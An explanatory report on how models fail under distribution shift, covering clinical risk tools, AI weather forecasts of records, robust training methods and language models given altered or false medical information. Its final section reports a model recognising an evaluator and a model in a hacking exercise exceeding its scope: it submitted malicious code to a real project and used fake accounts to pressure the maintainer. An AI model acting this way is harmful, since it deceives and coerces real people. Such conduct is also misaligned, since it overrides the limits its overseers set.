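The losses in AUROC range from almost nothing to more than 0.1. Some of the larger ones can be explained by which patients were studied. Two of the three studies of the tool for predicting death within a year included only cancer patients, who are harder to rank because they are all seriously ill, and found AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73. The third study covered 215,731 older adults and found 0.82, which is closer to Epic's figure but still well below it. However, hospitals with poor results may be less likely to publish them, in which case the true averages are lower than the pooled ones.

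A tool's average performance is also a poor guide to how well it will work at any one hospital. The deterioration tool matched Epic's figure overall, but its AUROC was 0.63 in one group of COVID-19 patients and 0.85 at one of the Yale New Haven hospitals. For every tool, Patel and colleagues attribute at least 93% of the variation between results to real differences between the studies rather than chance. They recommend that hospitals run a model silently on their own patients before using it.

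### Weather outside the historical record

Weather forecasting is a cleaner test of distribution shift than medicine. The laws of physics stay the same, so a record heatwave is close to pure covariate shift, and forecasters soon learn whether they were right.

Physics-based models calculate the weather from equations for the atmosphere. AI models learn from past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction of several decades of global conditions produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). AI models run much faster than physics-based ones and are now often more accurate on average.

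Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on record-breaking weather in 2018 and 2020. They counted a record when a place was hotter, colder or windier than in the same calendar month of any year from 1979 to 2017, the period that supplied nearly all of the training data. On ordinary weather, most of the AI models beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. On the records, HRES was more accurate at almost every range, with its largest lead in forecasts for the next few days. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft ceiling near the most extreme value in the training data. The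 AI models also tended to fail on the same events, so agreement among them is weaker evidence that a forecast is right than it would be if their errors were independent.

A controlled experiment supports the idea that missing examples can cause such failures. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a model called FourCastNet, including one on all the data from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data without tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. They then tested the versions on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class. The versions were about equally accurate on global weather, the usual test, but the one trained without strong storms could not forecast a Category 5.

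The model did show promise when its training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean, because it could learn from those elsewhere. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because other regions had seen similar extremes. Events missing from the training data for the whole planet therefore seem much harder to predict than those missing for only one region.

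Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that comparisons like that of Zhang and colleagues are unfair. The AI models in question learn by minimising squared error, and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 30% chance of 40°C tomorrow and a 70% chance of 34°C. The best forecast by this measure is

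$$0.3\times 40+0.7\times 34=35.8$$

If the temperature reaches 40°C, this forecast is 4.2 degrees too low, even though it used the right probabilities. HRES simulates a single possible future, so it will sometimes forecast the full 40°C. A test that includes only record-breaking days therefore favours HRES over the average. An averaging model would also make larger errors on larger records, so that pattern alone does not prove that a model failed to extrapolate.

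Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by also comparing the models on false alarms and missed records over a range of thresholds, and HRES still performed better. But *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses a statistical method to convert each model's single forecast into probabilities, then compares those probabilities. GraphCast and Fuxi were the most informative in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds. Their forecasts seem to contain information about extremes that a user who reads the raw temperature won't see.

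The newest AI models avoid the problem by producing an ensemble, a set of different forecasts. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to forecast records poorly too, since they learn from the same historical data. Wessel and colleagues tested two of them, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022. They counted a record as missed if it was hotter than every forecast in the ensemble. They also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if a record occurred, 0 if not).

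| Ensemble | Heat records missed | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physics-based | 39–45% | (baseline) |
| ECMWF with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The second row matters because weather services usually correct their raw forecasts before issuing them. After a simple correction, the physics-based ensemble no longer missed more records than the AI ensembles, but this was partly because it forecast too many records. The AI ensembles still gave better probabilities.

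The size of the AI models' advantage on heat records depends on which dataset they are checked against. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis for their main comparison. It contained 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Against ERA5, the results were mixed. Against 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles again did better, but 50–52% of the station records were still hotter than anything they had forecast, compared with 62–63% for the raw physics-based ensemble.

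Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the positions of tropical cyclones better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they compared in 2025. But it underestimated peak winds, which ECMWF's ensemble predicted more accurately. One likely reason is that the training data, ERA5, understates cyclone winds, so a model that reproduces it perfectly will too.

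Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones also learns from a database of nearly 5,000 observed storms. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that its five-day forecasts of storm position were off by an average of 230 km in 2023 and 2024, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. WeatherNext Cyclones also predicted wind speed better than a specialised US physics-based model. At longer ranges, an average of several conventional models predicted wind speed better than WeatherNext Cyclones alone. Combining the two worked better than the conventional average for up to five days ahead.

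This is strong evidence that better training data can fix a weakness on extremes. It is consistent with Sun and colleagues' findings, because WeatherNext Cyclones had many strong storms to learn from. It remains unclear whether AI models can forecast events stronger than any in their training data. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), a model produced realistic rainstorms longer and more intense than any in its training set. But that model generates plausible storms for risk studies, which is easier than forecasting when and where a real one will strike.

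### Robotaxis in rare road conditions

A robotaxi has no driver to correct the mistakes it makes in unfamiliar conditions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has found in its own analyses that its cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Even a fleet with that record could mishandle an unusual situation, such as a freeway closed for construction.

Extra crashes at road closures would barely change a fleet's safety record, because rare conditions hardly affect an average. If closures made up 0.1% of a fleet's miles and its cars crashed ten times as often there as elsewhere, its overall crash rate would rise by less than 1%. A low overall crash rate is therefore good evidence about safety on ordinary trips but almost none about safety at closures. Human drivers also drive into roadworks by mistake, but they do so independently, whereas cars that run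 the same software can all make the same mistake at the same closure.

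## Training methods meant to withstand shift

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training examples. A model can lower this average by relying on shortcuts, and rare conditions barely affect the average, so researchers have proposed many other training methods. Each assumes something about how deployment will differ from training, and can fail when that assumption is wrong.

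### Importance weighting

Importance weighting is a method for covariate shift. It multiplies each training example's loss by a weight w, which is how much more common that input is in deployment than in training:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\qquad w(x)=\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

If 10% of the training patients are over 80, compared with 30% at the new hospital, each patient over 80 counts three times and each younger patient counts 0.78 times. These weights make the training mix match the deployment mix, so if P(y | x) is the same in both places, the weighted average of the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss in deployment.

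To calculate the weights, developers need inputs from deployment, though not labels. They can train a classifier to tell the two hospitals' records apart and convert its probabilities into weights. But developers often don't know in advance what the deployment data will look like, as Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*.

Large weights also make the estimate less precise. If 1% of the training patients resemble half of the patients at the new hospital, each gets a weight of 50. By a standard rule of thumb, 1,000 training patients then give only as precise an estimate as about 40 equally weighted ones. Reweighting cannot make up for a type of patient missing from the training data. It also has little effect on a large neural network that fits every training example almost perfectly, because hardly any loss is left to reweight.

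Importance weighting does not remove shortcuts either. In the pneumonia example, the patch and the marker conflict more often at the new hospital, so the method gives more weight to training cases where they conflict. But the marker is right in most of those cases, so the model still follows it.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) divides the training data into groups and minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

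$$\min_{f}\;\max_{g}\;R_g(f)$$

Here R_g(f) is the average loss of model f in group g. The average loss over any mix of the groups cannot exceed the loss in the worst group. If the worst-group loss is low, the average loss therefore stays low however common each group becomes, as long as the cases within each group stay the same.

In the pneumonia example, one group could be the 950 patients whose marker matches the diagnosis and the other the 50 whose marker does not. A model that relies on the marker misdiagnoses everyone in the second group, while one that relies on the patch misdiagnoses 20% of each group. Group DRO therefore trains the model to rely on the patch. This lowers accuracy at the training hospital from 95% to 80%, but accuracy stays at 80% at the new hospital.

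Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) requires someone to know which groups matter and label them. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that any population with two or more groups contains at least one whose omission either makes group DRO no better than empirical risk minimization (ERM) for the remaining groups or allows a solution that is worse than ERM for the omitted group.

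Group DRO can help even when group labels are incomplete. On CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, Gourabathina and colleagues trained group DRO with labels for race but not gender. Its accuracy for the worst-off combination of race and gender was 69.6%, compared with 41.7% for ERM, but its average accuracy was lower, at 80.9% compared with 88.6%.

Another variant, CVaR DRO, needs no group labels for training because it minimises the loss on the hardest share of examples. On intensive care records, its accuracy for the worst-off group was 38.3%, compared with 72.1% for ERM. When the researchers used race labels to choose its settings, this accuracy rose to 76.3%. So even a method that trains without group labels may need them for tuning. Delzer and Bender found that tuning becomes unreliable when the validation data contain very few cases from minority groups, which is common in medicine.

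Other forms of DRO replace the groups with a distance r, and minimise the worst loss over every distribution within that distance of the training data. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, analyse the choice of r. If r is too small, the deployment data may lie farther than r from the training data, but a larger r makes the model more cautious and can raise its loss. Developers can choose r sensibly if they know roughly how large the shift will be, but it is hard to justify a choice without any information about the shift.

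### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs training data from at least two environments, such as hospitals. It looks for a model whose scores suit all of them equally well. The version in common use is:

$$\min_{f}\;\sum_{e}\left[R_e(f)+\alpha\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

R_e is the loss in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies all the model's scores. If moving w away from 1 would lower the loss in some environment, the model is overconfident or underconfident there, and the second term adds a penalty. The constant α scales the penalty.

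Suppose the marker in the pneumonia example matches the diagnosis 95% of the time at one training hospital and 85% at another, while the patch matches 80% of the time at both. The best weight for the marker alone is 2.94 at the first hospital and 1.73 at the second. Because no single weight is best at both, IRM penalizes a model that relies on the marker. The best weight for the patch alone is 1.39 at both hospitals, so a model that relies only on the patch incurs no penalty. With a large enough α, IRM produces a model that relies on the patch, even though the marker is more accurate at both hospitals.

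If the marker matched equally often at the two hospitals, IRM would have no basis for rejecting it. In experiments on text, Grunenwald and colleagues likewise found that IRM reduces to ERM when the environments do not differ.

When the label causes the features, as in diagnosis, IRM also requires the outcome to be about equally common in every environment. In the data that Zech and colleagues pooled, pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at another. The same cloudy patch on an X-ray then implies very different risks at the two hospitals, so IRM could penalise the core feature too.

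Grunenwald and colleagues planted shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, making them stronger in one training environment than in the other. In the test data, the shortcuts pointed to the wrong answer. Across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, invariant risk minimization (IRM) was 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points more accurate on the test data than empirical risk minimization (ERM). On data like the training data, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate.

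They also used real biographies, in which gender correlates with profession. When they reversed this correlation in the test data, average accuracy at telling two professions apart was 43% with ERM and 79% with IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies are similar, IRM reached only 47%, which is worse than guessing.

These tests favour IRM, because the researchers built the environments to expose the shortcut and then reversed it completely. They also trained only the last layer of a small language model. Earlier studies they review used naturally occurring environments, such as genres of writing, and found little or no benefit from IRM.

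### Augmentation, pretraining and adaptation in use

Data augmentation trains a model on altered copies of its examples, such as cropped, flipped or recoloured images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes this as "feature removal", since a model that has to give the same answer for an image in many colours learns to ignore colour. Developers therefore need to know which features to remove. Pasting random markers onto chest X-rays would make the markers useless for identifying the hospital, but Zech and colleagues' network could recognise the hospital from most other parts of the image. Augmentation can also remove core features, such as colour, which may carry information in a stained tissue sample.

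A more targeted approach is to find out what a model relies on and then create examples that break the pattern. Delzer and Bender compared several correction methods on small image datasets with strong shortcuts. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender had helped to develop. It alters images just enough to change the model's answer and adds them to the training data. (Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the model, can reduce both ordinary accuracy and robustness to natural shift, according to *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026).)

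Most developers now start with a model that someone else has pretrained on a huge, varied dataset, then fine-tune it on their own examples. One such model, CLIP, was pretrained on images paired with text. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of methods for labelling the parts of an image, reports that older methods tried to extract general features from a narrow dataset, while newer ones try to preserve those that a pretrained model already has. Fine-tuning on a single hospital's images, for example, could overwrite these features. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) tries to prevent this by updating only selected parameters.

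Relying on pretraining for robustness assumes that the pretraining data covered conditions similar to the new ones. It also makes robustness harder to measure, since a model trained on much of the web may already have seen images like those in the test. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the field's standard definition of the problem, which requires an unseen test setting, does not address pretraining.

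Test-time adaptation adjusts a model while it is in use, without new labels. A well-known method, Tent, changes some of the model's parameters to make its predictions on incoming data more confident. This helps if the model is already mostly right, but at the new hospital in the pneumonia example, it would make predictions based on the marker even more confident. *Data Curation Matters* (Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tent performs poorly on tabular data, the rows and columns that make up most medical and financial records, and that DRO often falls short there too. It also reports that changes in P(y | x) are much more common in such data than in the image tests researchers usually use.

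A model can also adapt by using facts about the new setting. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) argues for giving the model metadata about where an input comes from and adjusting its predictions accordingly. When P(y | x) differs between settings, a model that ignores the setting cannot be right in all of them.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, which means training a model to do well in settings it has not seen. They had tested these methods on different datasets and tuned them in different ways. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test, DomainBed, and trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image datasets. Each time, they held out one setting for testing, such as cartoons, and trained on the others, such as photographs and sketches.

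The table shows accuracy in the held-out settings for four of the methods. CORAL trains a network to give its internal features the same average and spread in every setting. The "coloured digits" are handwritten numerals that researchers have coloured so that models can use colour as a shortcut for predicting the label.

| Method | Average, seven datasets | Coloured digits | Coloured digits, tuned on the held-out setting |
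|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 51.7% | 57.6% |

No method beat the average of empirical risk minimization (ERM) by more than one point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's strong results to a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning, and say that other methods might improve on it with similar care.

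The last two columns help explain why IRM does so well in some studies and so badly in others. IRM could avoid the colour shortcut only when the researchers chose its settings using labelled examples from the held-out environment. A developer who had such examples could simply train on them. When the researchers instead used data like the training data, they favoured versions that used the shortcut, because those scored higher.

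*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) compared training methods on medical data and found that domain generalization methods clearly beat empirical risk minimization (ERM) only when there was an extremely strong shortcut in the training data. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained on data without the shortcut.

Newer comparisons have found similar results. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* cites a 2025 result in which a better-tuned version of ERM beat all recent methods on DomainBed. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several types of input, such as video and sound. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods and call the gains from those methods marginal.

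Some training methods meant to withstand shift can outperform standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM). In recognising actions on video, the best method in each comparison beat ERM by about two to six points, and in diagnosing motor faults, the best one scored 78.2%, compared with 69.9% for ERM. But a developer cannot know in advance which method will do best. MBCD often came first on videos of people cooking but came last on motors, where it did worse than ERM. A network trained on data from the new conditions diagnosed 99.9% of the motor faults correctly, so a small labelled sample from deployment may help more than any of these methods.

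Group DRO's success on CheXpert is compatible with these results, because it improved accuracy for the worst-off group but lowered average accuracy, which is what DomainBed measures in a new setting. Well-tuned ERM on varied data is a sensible default. The specialized methods are most promising when developers know which shortcut or group to worry about and have data that expose it.

### Accuracy on the line

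Ordinary training is hard to beat partly because better accuracy in the old setting often brings better accuracy in the new one. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models on pairs of datasets and plotted each model's in-distribution accuracy against its OOD accuracy. On a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, the points often formed an almost straight line.

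A linear relationship with in-distribution accuracy explained 99.6% of the variation in out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy among 219 models trained on ImageNet and tested on a newer collection of similar photographs. It explained 98.4% among 162 models trained on satellite images and tested on later ones. The models still lost accuracy on the new data, but by a predictable amount. Larger training sets, longer training and different training settings changed both accuracies without changing the relationship between them.

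Researchers use the line to separate two ways of improving. Effective robustness is a model's height above the line, or how much better it does in the new setting than its accuracy in the old one would predict:

$$\text{effective robustness}(f)=A_Q(f)-L(A_P(f))$$

A_P and A_Q are the model's accuracies in the old and new settings, and L is the accuracy the line predicts in the new setting. Suppose the line predicts 70% for a model that scores 85% in the old setting, and 84% for a model that scores 95%. A model that scores 85% in the old setting and 76% in the new one has an effective robustness of 6 points. A model that scores 95% and 82% has an effective robustness of −2 points, but it is still more accurate than the first model in both settings.

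Pretraining sometimes changes the linear relationship between models' accuracy on data like their training data and their accuracy on shifted data. In wildlife photographs from new camera locations, Miller and colleagues found that pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch. With satellite images, both groups followed the same line.

The pattern did not hold on the study's medical dataset of tissue samples that may contain breast cancer. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from the training hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. The hospitals stained and photographed their samples differently. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

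Shortcuts can even reverse the slope. In the pneumonia example, the marker model beats the patch model at the training hospital but does worse at the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can make the correlation negative. Fitting the wrong labels can then raise in-distribution accuracy while lowering accuracy elsewhere.

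A strong correlation can also be misleading. Mattioli and colleagues trained models to predict whether US workers earned more than $50,000, using records that a language model had converted into lists of numbers. Many of the resulting models gave the same answer for everyone. The accuracy of such a model is just the share of people for whom that answer is correct, so these models cluster on the plot and can make the line seem to fit well even if the models whose predictions vary from person to person do not follow it. A hospital relying on the line should therefore check that its models do not give every patient the same answer. It also needs labelled cases from the new setting to draw the line at all.

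### Absolute and relative robustness in traffic prediction

A model may lose little accuracy after a shift because its accuracy was already low. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from robustness in models that predict where vehicles will go, which self-driving cars need for planning. They took about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo and used three different methods to choose an unusual portion to hold out for testing. They then compared four leading designs with a naive predictor, a small network that receives only a vehicle's own past path and no information about the road or other traffic.

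One of the tests used held-out scenes with unusual road layouts. The table shows how far the best of each model's six predictions was from the vehicle's actual final position.

| Model | Familiar layouts | New layouts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 8.04 m | 7.68 m | −5% |
| AutoBot | 2.53 m | 3.46 m | +37% |
| SceneTransformer | 3.88 m | 4.56 m | +17% |
| MTR | 3.24 m | 3.49 m | +8% |
| Wayformer | 2.72 m | 2.93 m | +8% |

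Every predictor's error grew except the naive one's, which fell but is still more than twice AutoBot's. It fell because the new layouts were mostly long, straight roads, where information about the road matters less.

Navarro and colleagues summarise such results in two scores. Quality compares a model's errors with those of the naive predictor, and stability compares them with the same model's errors after an ordinary random split of the data. Higher is better for both. Averaged over the three tests, Wayformer had the highest quality, at 2.80, and the naive predictor had the highest stability, at 1.03. AutoBot came second in quality and last in stability. Because the naive predictor was the worst at predicting position, stability alone is a poor basis for choosing a model.

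Percentages exaggerate the difference in stability. In another test, the researchers deleted road users who did not affect the vehicle from scenes that contained many of them. The naive predictor's error grew by 12% and Wayformer's by 21%, but these increases were 1.4 metres for the naive predictor and only 0.5 metres for Wayformer. The researchers trained each model only once per test, so small differences between scores may be due to chance.

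Three of the models predicted the vehicle's position far more accurately than the naive predictor, which had no information about other traffic, but their predicted paths ran into other road users more often. In the third test, which held out the most safety-critical scenes, their predicted paths came within 25 cm of another road user's actual path in 6.6% to 7.8% of scenes, compared with 5.3% for the naive predictor and 3.2% for AutoBot.

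## Language models as advisers on unfamiliar cases

A sepsis model or a traffic model does one job, but people ask large language models for advice on almost anything. Developers train these models to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of web pages, books and other documents, then train them further to give useful answers. The collection covers nearly every subject, so it is less obvious what "outside the training data" means for a language model than for a network trained on one hospital's X-rays. Few medical topics will be missing from the collection, but a particular question can still differ from anything in it.

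### Four ways a question can be new

Some questions concern events after the training cutoff, the date of the newest documents in the training data. If a regulator withdraws a drug a month after the cutoff, the model may keep recommending it. This is concept shift, because the correct answer has changed although the question is the same.

Other questions depend on private or local facts, such as a patient's chart or a hospital's own dosing protocol. A later training cutoff would not help with these, because the facts were never in public documents. The model may also fill the gap with a similar fact from somewhere else. *Right Number, Wrong State* (2026) describes a test for this, in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to recall figures set by US state policy without any tools. It sorts the wrong answers into outdated figures for the right state, federal figures, and figures from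 another state. Newer training data could fix an outdated figure, but another state's figure may be current and still wrong for the person asking.

A question can also combine familiar things in a way that hardly anyone has written about. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, give the example of measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb. Doctors often recheck a doubtful reading, and OpenAI's o1 followed that pattern, falsely claiming that special cuffs exist for measuring blood pressure on the forehead.

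Finally, a question can match a familiar one except for a single decisive detail. In another of Kim and colleagues' questions, a patient is taking a blood thinner. In medical texts, blood thinners often lead to bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain. Rare combinations and changed details are both covariate shift, since the medicine is the same and only the cases are unusual. With a rare combination, the model has few similar examples to learn from. A changed detail is more misleading because the model has many similar examples, and nearly all of them point to the wrong answer, much as the marker did in the pneumonia example.

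### Altered exam questions

Researchers can test for this weakness by altering questions that a model already answers correctly. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of multiple-choice medical questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. A model that works out the answer should select the new option, while one that matches the question to a familiar option may select the closest one remaining. The table shows the results for three of the six models.

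| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 points |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 points |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 81% | 43% | 38 points |

The other three models lost between 26 and 37 points. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which lost the least, are reasoning models, trained to write out their working at length before they answer.

Part of the drop may reflect harder questions rather than reliance on familiar patterns. A model can get the original question right just by finding the option that fits best, but to get the altered one right it has to be sure that every remaining option is wrong, which is probably harder for people too. Bedi and colleagues did not give the altered questions to doctors, so their study can't separate the two effects. The study is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs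 from 3 to 19 points.

Kim and colleagues tested physicians and language models on 100 questions. Each question combined a familiar cue with a fact or context that rules out the usual response, and about half included an option to seek more information. Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and o1 scored 48%. Most of the physicians got the same 20 questions wrong. The researchers designed the questions around a weakness they expected language models to have, so the 14-point gap between the physicians and the best model is not an estimate of how they would compare on ordinary patients.

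Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, use a design that deals with more of these problems. They built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The altered case in each pair is nearly a copy of the original, but the findings that distinguish the original disease from a similar one now point to the similar one. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96% of them. If x is the original case, y its diagnosis and x′ the altered case, the main measure is:

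$$\text{bias trap rate}=\Pr\big(f(x')=y\;\big|\;f(x)=y\big)$$

The trap rate is how often a model repeats the original diagnosis for the altered case, counting only pairs where it got the original right, so a model that doesn't know the original disease can't raise the rate. Chen and colleagues tested 17 systems and found that the leading models were accurate on the original cases but had high trap rates. In more than 35% of its errors, GPT-5's written reasoning did not mention the changed findings at all. When it did mention them, it often gave them too little consideration or explained them away.

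GPT-5 was also one of the three models that had vetted the altered cases, and at least two of them had to approve a case for it to be included. So GPT-5 could probably recognise many of the correct diagnoses when asked whether the findings supported them, even if it would have missed them when diagnosing from scratch. If so, the problem is less a lack of medical knowledge than a failure to use it.

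### Newer models

The models named in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and there seems to be no published rerun of Bedi and colleagues' test on 2026 models. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash each answered 97% of 1,273 unaltered questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 95%. These scores don't show whether newer models still do worse on altered questions, because o3-mini scored 96% on Bedi and colleagues' original questions and still lost 16 points on the altered ones.

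Adding false information, a different kind of alteration, still caused large drops in accuracy in early 2026. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added one false sentence to each of 10,932 medical questions to support a particular wrong option. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at high reasoning effort, scored highest on the original questions, at 83.5%, but only 29.9% with the false sentence added. GPT-5.4 fell less from its original 81.3%, but 36% of its correct answers still became wrong. False claims that appeared to come from an authority, such as a clinical guideline or a discharge note, did the most damage, overturning 69.5% of correct answers.

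A panel of clinicians and researchers reviewed a sample of the questions and judged the original answer still correct in 84% of them. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be reasonable responses to questions whose answers had changed, but these are too few to account for a drop of 33 points.

Language models also remain sensitive to wording. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) presented a problem about conflicting constraints in a formal version and a scientific version. Claude Opus 4.8 found the best solution every time with the formal version, but the scientific framing affected the results of all the models, and it affected Claude models more than GPT models.

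The evidence on how far the gap has closed is therefore mixed. Reasoning models had already narrowed it on the missing-answer test by 2025, and their much stronger successors have probably narrowed it further. The models of early 2026 were still easy to mislead with false context, but newer versions have come out since and could perform quite differently.

### Retrieval and wrong records

Users can correct a model's outdated knowledge only if the model accepts claims in the prompt, so this tendency is not simply a defect. However, a guideline issued after the training cutoff and a false guideline both contradict what the model learned in training, and the model may have no way to tell them apart from the prompt alone.

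The usual way to give a language model new or local facts is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, an early test, found that retrieval from German guidelines on neurovascular disease raised the share of correct answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now obsolete, from 20% to 58%. The share that was plainly wrong fell from 33% to 15%, and the remaining answers were inaccurate but not plainly wrong.

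Retrieval helps only if the passages are right. In *CUE-R* (2026), GPT-5.2 answered 69 of 100 general-knowledge questions correctly with the original evidence, 48 when the researchers removed evidence and 49 when they replaced it. Without the right passages, a model can still use what it learned in training to answer questions like these, but not to identify a patient's current medication.

A stale medication list or an old map can thus mislead a language model in the same way as it misleads a sepsis model. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions about a hospital's protocols correctly from memory, 95% when it retrieves the current protocol and 10% when it retrieves an outdated one. If a tenth of the protocols on file are outdated, retrieval raises overall accuracy to 86.5%:

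$$0.9\times 95\%+0.1\times 10\%=86.5\%$$

In this example, retrieval would improve average accuracy as long as fewer than about 41% of the protocols were outdated. But for questions that depend on an outdated protocol, it cuts accuracy from 60% to 10%, and those answers come with a supporting document. A hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that the system was working well.

Tests of retrieval can hide this problem. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* acknowledges that some of its tests supplied the exact passage that contained the answer, which real search systems often fail to find. Models can also fail to use a good record. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), three GPT models ran chemistry simulations and could retrieve the simulator's report. They often didn't open it and instead answered from an output file they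 had designed, cutting off digits in the process. Asking them to round correctly didn't fix this, but telling them which output was authoritative did, as did pasting the report into the prompt when it was short enough.

Supplying more than one source may also help. When Zhou and colleagues gave the models a true sentence for the correct option and false sentences for all the others, average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added sentences. The stronger commercial models changed fewer than 10% of their correct answers. These conditions were favourable because the sources always included the truth. Extra sources would not help a hospital whose records all copy the same outdated entry, and an opponent can plant false records or hidden instructions.

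### Tests that a model can recognise

Moving from an evaluation to real use is itself a distribution shift. An exam question usually includes every fact needed to answer it and leaves out most of what is irrelevant, because its author knew the answer. Patients don't usually give every relevant fact or leave out the irrelevant ones. Performance can also change between exams. None of the models in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* reached the 65% pass mark on a medical licensing exam, although MedGemma 27B, a medical model, scores 87.7% on MedQA.

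Unlike an X-ray network, a capable language model can detect signs that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put an AI agent (a model that can use tools and act on its own) in a sealed-off computing environment. AISI reports that, despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name.

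In July 2026, a model made the opposite mistake and treated real people as part of a test. AISI had set several models a hacking exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the models had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

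The model had evidence that its surroundings were real, but it still treated the maintainer of the GitHub project as a character in the exercise. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews) quotes a passage of the model's reasoning that concludes "we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real". The model had to infer the date because its training data stop at a cutoff.

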